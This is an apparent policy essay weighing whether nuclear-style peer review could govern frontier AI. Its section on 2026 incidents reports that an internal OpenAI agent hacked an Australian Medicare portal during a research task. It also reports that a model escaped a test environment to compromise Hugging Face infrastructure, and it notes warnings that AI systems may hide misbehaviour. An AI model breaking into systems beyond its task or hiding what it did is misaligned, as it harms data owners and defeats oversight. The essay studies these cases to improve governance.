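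Trager, Harack and colleagues set out the most detailed early plan in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies. Each country's regulator would license and supervise the developers on its territory, and the organisation would check whether that oversight met agreed minimum standards.

Participating states would enforce certification through trade. They would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting advanced chips to them. A state might also have to write these bans into its own law to be certified. Governments would then have to act together to avoid punishing an offender, rather than to punish one as they normally do, which makes it harder for each of them to leave enforcement to others.

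This division of labour resembles the Convention's. National regulators oversee the companies, and outsiders assess the regulators. Trager and colleagues argue that this would also reassure countries with leading developers, which fear that foreign inspectors might take their technology. The Convention has no equivalent to the proposed penalty, which, like the export ban that Senator Graham wanted in 1994, would give a government a material reason to fix a weak regulator.

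A valuable certificate has drawbacks, however. A regulator may admit to fellow experts that it is short of inspectors if the worst result is a Challenge or a Suggestion, but it will be more guarded if its country could lose access to foreign markets as a result. Certifiers can also be wrong, as the 2007 mission to Japan was about NISA's independence. A similar mistake about an AI regulator would not only reassure other governments but also open their markets to the companies it regulates.

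The organisation could still use peer review to reach its decisions. One of the plan's models, the Financial Action Task Force, has its members evaluate one another's controls on money laundering.

Trager and colleagues wanted governments to settle the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit, starting with a small group of states if necessary. The Convention took almost three years, even though it set no minimum technical standards. Their plan needs such standards, and they accept that it can work only where countries agree on them.

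### Agencies that could inspect or stop training

Belfield's International AI Agency would check companies and data centres directly, but it would acquire this power in stages. Government AI safety institutes would first evaluate the newest advanced models and then share their data and methods. Governments would turn the shared methods into common standards at international summits. The agency would start monitoring by comparing companies' actions with their promises, and would later try out remote checks and audits of data centres.

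Under a separate agreement, countries without a certified system of AI regulation could not import the most advanced chips, which would put pressure on governments to take part. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models in a joint project.

The early stages resemble the exchange of experience among regulators at a Review Meeting. The later ones borrow from safeguards, and Belfield does not always distinguish the two. In one passage, Belfield writes that the IAEA "monitors the safety and security" of power plants to make sure that companies and states comply with safeguards. But the agency's safety missions are voluntary, so they offer no precedent for compulsory audits, though such audits might be a good idea for AI.

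China might also see the agreement to restrict chips, alongside an American-led project to use them, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for that reason, according to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz reviews. Under that plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities.

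Scholefield and colleagues would give the safety institutes more authority. Their treaty would cover every model, civilian or military, trained with more than a set amount of computing power. An international network of institutes would choose the limit and evaluate models during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If the institutes judged a risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure the developer paused. Scholefield and colleagues consider American and Chinese membership essential.

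They are among the few who borrow from the IAEA's visits to nuclear facilities, which include an assessment of safety culture, or how seriously an organisation takes safety in practice. Under their treaty, accredited auditors would assess this at AI developers. These audits would be closer to an OSART mission than to a safeguards inspection, but they would examine the company, and nobody would be responsible for examining the national regulator.

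The power to stop a model depends on tests that are still immature. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge this, quoting the British institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Their list of provisions also leaves out what would happen if the American and Chinese institutes disagreed. For security reasons, an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country. The other institutes would then have to rely on a government's account of its own companies, much as the Convention's parties rely on National Reports.

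The strictest plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a plan in which each state would ban training above a certain limit. For smaller but still substantial runs, the developer would have to report its code, data and expected computing power to an international technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also draws on nuclear safeguards. It notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the IAEA.

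The plans leave different tasks to national governments:

| Plan | What governments do | What outsiders check | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | License and supervise companies; restrict trade | Each state's oversight | Possible, as a basis for the certificate |
| Belfield | Write and apply national rules | Companies and, later, data centres | Safety institutes compare methods in the early stages |
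| Scholefield and colleagues | Enforce the treaty, including any pause | Models, security and company management | Institutes share the testing but do not review regulators |
| MIRI | Ban training above the limit | Code, data and training runs | None; inspectors must give approval |

### The arguments of 2026

OpenAI helped start the discussion with an international proposal, but in June 2026 it published one for the United States. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) sets out a federal framework that puts responsibility at the national level, in response to concerns that include cyberattacks, biological misuse and AI that speeds up its own development. OpenAI may still support an international body, since a country needs its own regulator before anyone abroad can review or certify it.

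A post on Völkerrechtsblog argued for a dedicated AI institution, starting from China's 2025 proposal for one and citing the founding of the IAEA as a precedent. In September 2026, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' own warnings about AI require urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Governments could respond with either an inspection treaty or an incentive convention, so this argument does not favour either national responsibility or peer review.

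A day later, former Irish president Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the chemical weapons inspectorate, argued in Time magazine that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI (*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, 2026). Their nuclear precedent is weapons, not reactor safety. Robinson had earlier called for "binding, globally agreed regulations" in a statement for The Elders, a group of former leaders that she chaired, because she did not trust voluntary agreements between companies and a few governments. A treaty like the Convention, which is binding but sets no detailed common rules, would only partly satisfy her.

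In November, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argued that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that people can verify, report and independently audit. The Convention already requires governments to report, but outside verification and audits would go further.

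## AI failures across borders and the first joint oversight, 2026

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent at OpenAI broke into an Australian government website while carrying out a task to research medical spending. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself using software tools. This one first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

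Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the episode from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards it usually applies to its public models.

### Three months to reach the prime minister

OpenAI's security staff found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September they emailed the public address for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agency's staff noticed the email during a daily check the next afternoon and confirmed the fault on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email.

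OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and about 29 more to report it, and the Australian government then took nine days to inform its top leaders. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radiation alarms alerted Sweden within about two days, but Australia apparently had to rely on OpenAI to tell it about the breach. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations in late September.

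The known harm was small. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. These findings were OpenAI's own, but Albanese also said there was a clear indication that the agent had obtained no personal details. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) relays a Guardian report that the agent also reached three other government systems.

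According to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, OpenAI had reported another incident on 21 July, in which one of its models escaped from a closed test environment and compromised infrastructure belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Australian government's review of the Medicare breach, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, mentions comparable incidents outside Australia that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed later, and warns that more are likely.

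### Who had to warn Australia?

No treaty required anyone to warn Australia. The 1986 notification treaty covers only radioactive releases, and governments have not agreed on an equivalent for AI. Australian law imposed no specific duty to report AI incidents either. Its data-breach rules concern personal information and require the organisation that holds it, in this case Services Australia itself, to notify.

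In OpenAI's home state, California, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers since January 2026 to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. The breach probably did not qualify, because the definition mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk. Even if it had, the act did not require California officials to pass the report on to the Australian government.

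The government review found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's own procedures, which officials had designed for malicious cyber attacks, not for novel incidents like this one. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of the Australian parliament and described new internal measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The committee could question the company, but it could not make an American official explain how the United States supervises OpenAI.

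On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalise companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The Guardian reported that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach. Albanese did not directly say whether the breach would have violated the proposed laws.

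A deadline that started when a company discovered an incident would have saved at most four weeks in this case. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. To shorten that period, someone would have to check how well the company monitors its own agents, and most of that monitoring happens outside Australia.

Two of the recommendations may also conflict. One would protect companies that disclose incidents and near misses, so that they report promptly. Another would introduce criminal penalties for serious failures to comply, and a new offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. If a report could lead to prosecution, a company's lawyers may advise it to say little. The Convention on Nuclear Safety avoids this problem by having no penalties.

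The review also advises Australia to keep encouraging AI companies to do research and training there, "to maximise leverage" over them. In other words, Australia would gain influence by becoming more of a host state, a country with legal authority over a developer or its main computing sites. Most countries can't expect to attract a frontier developer, so they must rely on the governments that already have one.

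### What the European Union could show its peers

If those governments had to write National Reports on AI, the European Union would have the most law to describe. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

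Reviewers could therefore ask about a named authority with legal powers, as they do about a nuclear regulator. They could ask how many technical staff it has and how often it has tested a model itself. They could also ask about its independence, because the Commission's AI Office both enforces these rules and promotes the use of AI in Europe.

The Union has power over American companies mostly because they want to sell in Europe, not because of where their laboratories are. Incidents like the Medicare breach test the limits of that power because the agent was not a product on sale. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such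 testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, European regulators could supervise the models that companies sell but not the experiments that led to these incidents.

### Promises and bills in the United States

The United States is home to most of the leading developers, but at federal level it would mainly have voluntary promises to report. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January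 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

An outside auditor with good access could examine the monitoring that failed to catch the Medicare breach for weeks, so the accord might be more useful in such cases than a law on product sales. But each company hires its own auditor, and breaking a voluntary promise is not illegal. A foreign reviewer would also want to know whether any government official reads the audits.

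Members of Congress had put forward three main proposals by 4 December, none of them yet law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.
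- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This is the closest of the three to a reactor licence, although a nuclear operator needs permission before it starts the reactor, not just before it sells the electricity.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

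The Commerce Department also promotes American business. If one of these bills passed, foreign reviewers could question the new regulator's independence, as they could have done with NISA in Japan.

### China's filing system

China has had binding rules since August 2023, when the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued by its internet regulator and six other agencies, took effect. A company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators can inspect the company and require it to explain its training data and algorithms. On paper, these powers are stronger than those any American federal agency has over frontier models.

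However, much of the system concerns what chatbots tell the Chinese public, and the measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The measures probably wouldn't cover an internal agent that broke into a foreign computer, though other Chinese laws might. Reviewers would therefore need to ask how Chinese regulators supervise models before release.

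### Joint calls for an institution

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks United Nations members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

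The leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the call. They included Albanese, whose government had learned of the Medicare breach days earlier, and the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. The call therefore mostly expresses what countries without a leading developer want from the few that have one.

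Singapore went a little further five days later. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should explore all options, including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, the kind of treaty that Villalobos and Maas had examined. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that Balakrishnan thought it too late to halt AI development because of great-power rivalry and the money at stake. Instead, he wanted common rules and perhaps an institution with some of the functions of the IAEA or the International Telecommunication Union, and insisted that every state should have a meaningful stake in it.

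Balakrishnan's proposal was the only official one that autumn to point to a particular kind of treaty. The treaty could include national reports and peer reviews, but he gave no draft or timetable. It is also unclear from the reference to the IAEA whether Singapore had in mind the agency's safety advice or its weapons inspectors.

### The Paris declaration

President Emmanuel Macron of France brought companies into the talks. On 9 November about 50 participants, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, met in Paris and by video to discuss AI safety. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signatories. France, Japan and the United Kingdom, which had not joined the September call, signed the declaration, but Australia, Germany and Singapore did not. Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both.

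*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft thus accepted international commitments that their own government had not. Unlike nuclear operators under the Convention, the American companies answered for themselves, and the United States did not promise to supervise them.

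Under the commitments, developers will create ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, so this would apply to an agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal. The signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. They also accept that national authorities should oversee compliance with safety standards, and that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

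The text is much weaker, however, on incident reporting. The signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. They set no deadline and do not require a company or its host state to warn the country affected. Outside evaluators get access only where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. A stricter text might have lost some signatures, and the negotiators of the nuclear treaty faced the same trade-off. In this case, though, the two most important states did not sign even the weaker version.

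### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

Chinese and American experts focused on military accidents. In September, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals from a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Baptista and Chen (2026) reported in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that Sisson argued only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyber attack on the other side's nuclear command systems. Jiang proposed similar limits and a military hotline, so either government could quickly tell the other that an AI operation was accidental or unauthorised.

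A hotline resembles the 1986 notification treaty more than the Convention, and it might not work in a crisis. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials would not answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Neither government had endorsed the proposals when they appeared. The two had planned talks on AI before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping expected on 24 September. On 27 September, Garekar still described their efforts to set up a dialogue as "nascent".

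Chinese and American institutions are also poorly matched. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI, alongside nuclear weapons and missiles. In the United States, the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share the subject. Arms control officials could agree on a hotline, but they would be less suited to discussing how a regulator checks a company's test environment.

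### The institutes' network and the OECD's questionnaire

Two older arrangements already do some of the work a peer review would require. The first is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which government AI safety institutes launched under another name in November 2024. Its founding members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Australia, but not China. Members have tested models together to find out why their results differ, and the Paris signatories want the network to make testing methods and results easier to compare.

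Like a Country Group, this gives experts from different governments a reason to meet regularly. They compare ways of testing models, but nobody has to defend a national system of supervision. Membership does not give an institute a legal right to enter a developer's premises or see an unreleased model, and it did not give Australia an early warning of the Medicare breach.

The second arrangement is a reporting scheme run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The G7 agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 as part of the Hiroshima process. Since February 2025, companies have been able to fill in an OECD questionnaire on how they follow the code, including how they identify risks, secure their models and assign responsibility for safety. The OECD publishes the answers.

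These answers are the nearest equivalent to National Reports, and they are public from the start. But a company can decline to take part, and no government vouches for what it reports about itself. Other companies and governments can read the answers, but there is no meeting where the company must answer their questions.

The table compares these steps with the nuclear treaty.

| | Duty | Report | Review by peers | On-site access | Consequence |
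|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Binding on states | National Report | Yes | By invitation | Repeated finding |
| Finnish and Norwegian call | None | Asks governments to share incident reports | None | Asks companies to give evaluators access | None |
| Singapore's framework convention | Possible | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Paris declaration | Political commitments by states and companies | Non-sensitive test results | None | Outside evaluation where "appropriate" | None |
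| US-China expert proposals | None yet | Hotline for incidents | None | None | None |
| Institutes' network | None | Shared methods and results | Of tests, not of regulators | No right of access | None |
| OECD scheme | Voluntary | Public questionnaire for companies | None | None | None |

The gap is widest in peer review. A government could ask the United States through diplomats how it supervises OpenAI's internal agents, but none of these arrangements would oblige Washington to answer. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during the United Kingdom's coming presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China.

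## Which conditions of nuclear peer review hold for frontier AI

Governments could fill that gap with a treaty modeled on the Convention on Nuclear Safety. But nuclear peer review depends on conditions that may not hold for AI, starting with each country's interest in the safety of other countries' nuclear plants.

### A stake in other countries' safety

AI meets this condition at least as well as nuclear power does. Fallout thins with distance, whereas OpenAI's agent could reach a government website in Australia as easily as one in California. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that cross-border harm is a normal result of how the industry works, because companies train, adapt and sell AI in different countries. In one of Tran's examples, a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model, and the chatbot misinforms patients. The local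 firm may be held responsible, but the law is unclear on what the American company owes the patients.

Like nuclear operators, AI companies also share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares their risks with the Three Mile Island accident. A disaster at one company would be rare but heavily publicised, and would hurt the whole industry because the public is already pessimistic about AI.

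Competition between the United States and China, however, works against peer review. Both want the most capable AI, and either might accept some danger to get it first. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which safety work can increase the risk because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. If the model is right, a peer review that spread good safety methods could speed up the race.

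This objection is strongest for methods that make a risky model seem ready for use. It is much weaker for questions about whether a regulator learns of incidents or can inspect a company, because no government wants an uncontrolled foreign AI agent in its health records, whichever country is ahead in AI.

### Regulators to review

When the Convention's parties first met in 1999, most countries with reactors had regulators with years of licensing experience, though some of those regulators were weak. AI regulators are much newer. The European Commission gained its main powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026, and Australia is still planning its regulator. The United States has no federal AI regulator, so a Country Group reviewing it today could ask little beyond when Congress intends to create one.

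The Convention requires its parties to have a regulator, and officials from China and Pakistan told GAO that the Convention had made theirs more independent. A treaty on AI could likewise help create the regulators it would review.

Finding reviewers may be harder. An IAEA mission to a nuclear regulator needs a dozen or more experienced people, mostly from other regulators. Few AI regulators have anyone to lend, and Tran expects countries' unequal capacity to oversee AI to make cross-border harm worse. Two of the studies in Hatz's review suggest dividing the work to ease the shortage. Private auditors would examine a company's management and security under public supervision, while public bodies would run the most safety-critical tests of its models. Foreign reviewers would then have to ask who chooses and pays the auditors, and whether any official reads their reports.

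### Change slow enough for a three-year cycle

Nuclear plants run for decades, so a weakness that reviewers find in 2023 will usually still matter in 2026. AI changes much faster. The most detailed evidence on its pace comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic had invited METR to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

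Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, between 12 August and 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised them.

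METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also found no bottleneck holding back further progress. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer can often grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger than they were.

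If Anthropic kept up its doubled rate of progress, the three years between Review Meetings would bring as much progress as six years at the earlier pace. Governments submit their National Reports seven months before a meeting, so a report on AI would be as out of date when it was discussed as a fourteen-month-old report would have been at the earlier pace.

Even people who follow the field closely misjudged the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Government reviewers who reviewed the field every three years would probably do worse.

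Defenders of peer review can reply that a Country Group examines the regulator, not the technology. A regulator's staffing, legal powers and independence change slowly, even in AI. Reviewers could still reasonably ask in 2029 whether a regulator can see models that a company uses only internally.

A three-year review cycle would be too slow for AI, but the parties to an AI treaty could meet more often. The Convention sets three years as the maximum interval and lets a majority call an extra meeting. Frequent outside review is possible, since METR published nine assessments of Anthropic or OpenAI between March and November 2026. Each of these covered a single company, though, and the last nuclear review took nineteen months from the forming of the country groups to the meeting. An annual review could work for AI if only the few states that host frontier developers had to submit full reports.

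### Willingness to disclose

Nuclear regulators can be fairly open with one another because an account of how a plant trains its operators seldom gives a foreign competitor much advantage. An AI developer's research methods, by contrast, are among its most valuable assets, and governments increasingly see them as a matter of national security.

The METR assessment suggests how much a cooperative company will reveal. Anthropic gave METR data on each main stage of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But it could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, as quoted by METR, was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

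METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. It could also say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. According to Bot Mutiny, that material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. It did so midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion on that question. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

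METR still contradicted its host, Anthropic. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the confidential version, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought it plausible the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

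METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing.

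This is an encouraging precedent for peer review, because a reviewer that had promised confidentiality still told the public that a company's account was misleading. The published Country Review Reports for Switzerland and Sweden contain nothing as blunt.

METR's review of Anthropic is less encouraging for review by foreign governments. Anthropic chose its reviewer and trusted METR with secrets it was determined to keep from other developers. A Country Group could include Chinese officials, and Anthropic would be very unlikely to show them material it had removed from the version of a report released to the American public. If it did, the US government would probably object.

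Secrets may leak eventually, but a company that gains even a few months by keeping one has good reason to redact it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that China could already obtain much of this information through spies, cyberattacks and staff who change jobs, so foreign inspectors would add little to the loss. Ord, one of the scholars Hatz reviews, similarly points out that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's very tight security.

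Reviewers of a regulator need much less information. They could ask whether American officials had read METR's full assessment, what they concluded from it, and whether they could have ordered Anthropic to finish the check it dropped. None of those answers would reveal how Anthropic trains a model. The answers might be embarrassing now, since Mowshowitz was still urging Congress in November to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

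*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of leading companies' safety and security. If a national regulator received such audits in full, foreign governments could review only how the regulator used them. But they would have to trust the regulator's account of the evidence, as the Convention's parties trusted Japan's.

### Agreed technical standards

Nuclear reviewers can measure a country against the IAEA's standards, even though these are not binding. Frontier AI has no equivalent standards. Hatz found that scholars who compare AI regulation with regulation in other industries worry that models are opaque and that safety goals may be ambiguous. The basic goals are clearer for a reactor, whose designers know they must keep the fuel cool and the radioactive material contained.

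The rate of AI progress is also hard to measure. METR based its main public estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Two competent regulators could therefore look at much the same data and disagree about whether the rate of progress had barely changed or nearly tripled. A treaty that limited the rate of progress would have to settle such disputes first.

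Governments could start instead with standards for how companies and regulators behave. Scholefield and colleagues explain that an audit of safety culture looks at whether employees understand the risks, how they communicate and how the organisation divides its resources. An auditor can assess these without knowing what a safe benchmark score would be. A regulator could also require companies to decide in advance which events they must report, as another study in Hatz's review recommends.

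Such standards would cover much of what went wrong in the Medicare case, including weeks of undetected activity and a warning sent to a public email address. They are also easier to meet only on paper. The 2007 mission to Japan applied an agreed standard on independence and still approved a regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. An AI developer could have a good reporting procedure and employees who take safety seriously, and still train a model that nobody knows how to control.

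### Few host states, two of them rivals

Thirty-seven parties to the Convention have nuclear plants, so a Country Group can usually include several experienced regulators whose countries have no particular dispute with the country under review. Only a few states host a frontier AI developer, and the most important are the United States and China.

A small number of participants has some advantages. Reviewers would have time to examine each regulator properly, which they can't do in Vienna with twelve countries to cover in five days. Peer pressure also tends to work best in small groups, as Washington noted. Rivalry need not prevent peer review, since China and the United States sat in the same Country Group in 2026, and China let American experts examine its nuclear regulator.

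Rivalry between the United States and China could make peer review harder for AI than for nuclear safety, where governments were not competing for military advantage over how to inspect a pressurised-water reactor. If Chinese officials found that American supervision of AI was weak, the US government might suspect them of trying to slow American companies. If American officials found the same about China, the Chinese government might expect the United States to use the finding to justify further export controls. If the review group had to reach consensus, as under the Convention, either government could also block such a finding.

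Most of the other reviewers would come from countries without a leading developer. These countries have a strong motive to ask questions, as the signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call showed, but they may lack the knowledge to judge the answers. Half the Convention's members without nuclear plants sent no written questions in 2026. Many countries without a leading AI developer also depend on American or Chinese technology and may not want to offend its supplier.

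According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could devastate the other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what makes it stable. AI Frontiers, by contrast, argues that both governments could come under pressure at about the same time, because mass unemployment, terrorism or rogue agents would cause turmoil everywhere, whichever country had developed the AI. That is possible, but neither government has signed this autumn's international declarations, and the pressure for a treaty may come only after an accident.

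### The chance to learn from a survivable accident

The Convention exists because of Chernobyl, and its parties strengthened their procedures after Fukushima. Both accidents were terrible for the people nearby, but every other country could study what had happened and change its own rules. Peer review depends heavily on such lessons, because reviewers mostly ask whether a government has acted on a known danger.

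People have already learned some lessons from AI incidents without serious harm. The known harm from the Medicare breach was small, and Australia announced a new regulator within five months. Companies can also replay an agent's actions from their logs, which is much easier than reconstructing events inside a melted reactor. In July, METR set out which questions an outside investigation of an AI incident should answer, what access investigators might need and how they should share the results. METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident in September.

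Small accidents do not always prepare people for large ones. Three Mile Island led American operators to review one another, but the Soviet Union classified information about it, and Japanese companies had trouble seeing why foreign incidents mattered to them. Some AI failures may also leave less evidence to learn from. METR warned in October that AI systems could hide their misbehaviour, so regulators might never learn of an accident.

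The worst AI disasters might leave nobody able to act on the lessons. Tran uses a classification by the scholar Louis Pauly that puts nuclear accidents among the less complex risks, though their effects last a long time. Tran argues that AI can produce every kind of risk in the classification, from defamation of an individual to a sudden attack on critical infrastructure. Some possible disasters would be more than any single state could remedy.

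Even a survivable disaster may give governments only a short time to agree. Zaidi and Dafoe found that governments seriously discussed international control of atomic energy between 1944 and 1951, before the Cold War made it impossible. Experts drafted the two treaties of 1986 in less than four weeks, but the IAEA already had guidelines on both subjects. Governments that want a treaty after an AI disaster would do well to draft it beforehand.

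### The weakest link in numbers

It matters which countries a treaty reaches. Suppose, for example, that five states host frontier AI developers. Four are careful, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in any year. The fifth has a 10 per cent chance. The chance that at least one has a failure that year is 1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.90), or about 13.5 per cent.

| Change | Chance of at least one failure in a year |
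|---|---|
| None | 13.5% |
| Halve the risk in the four careful states | 11.8% |
| Eliminate the risk in the four careful states | 10.0% |
| Halve the risk in the weak state | 8.7% |
| Halve the risk in all five | 6.9% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real risks. With these numbers, halving the weak state's risk would reduce the overall risk more than eliminating the risk from the other four states. If nothing changed, the chance of at least one failure in the three years between Review Meetings would be about 35 per cent.

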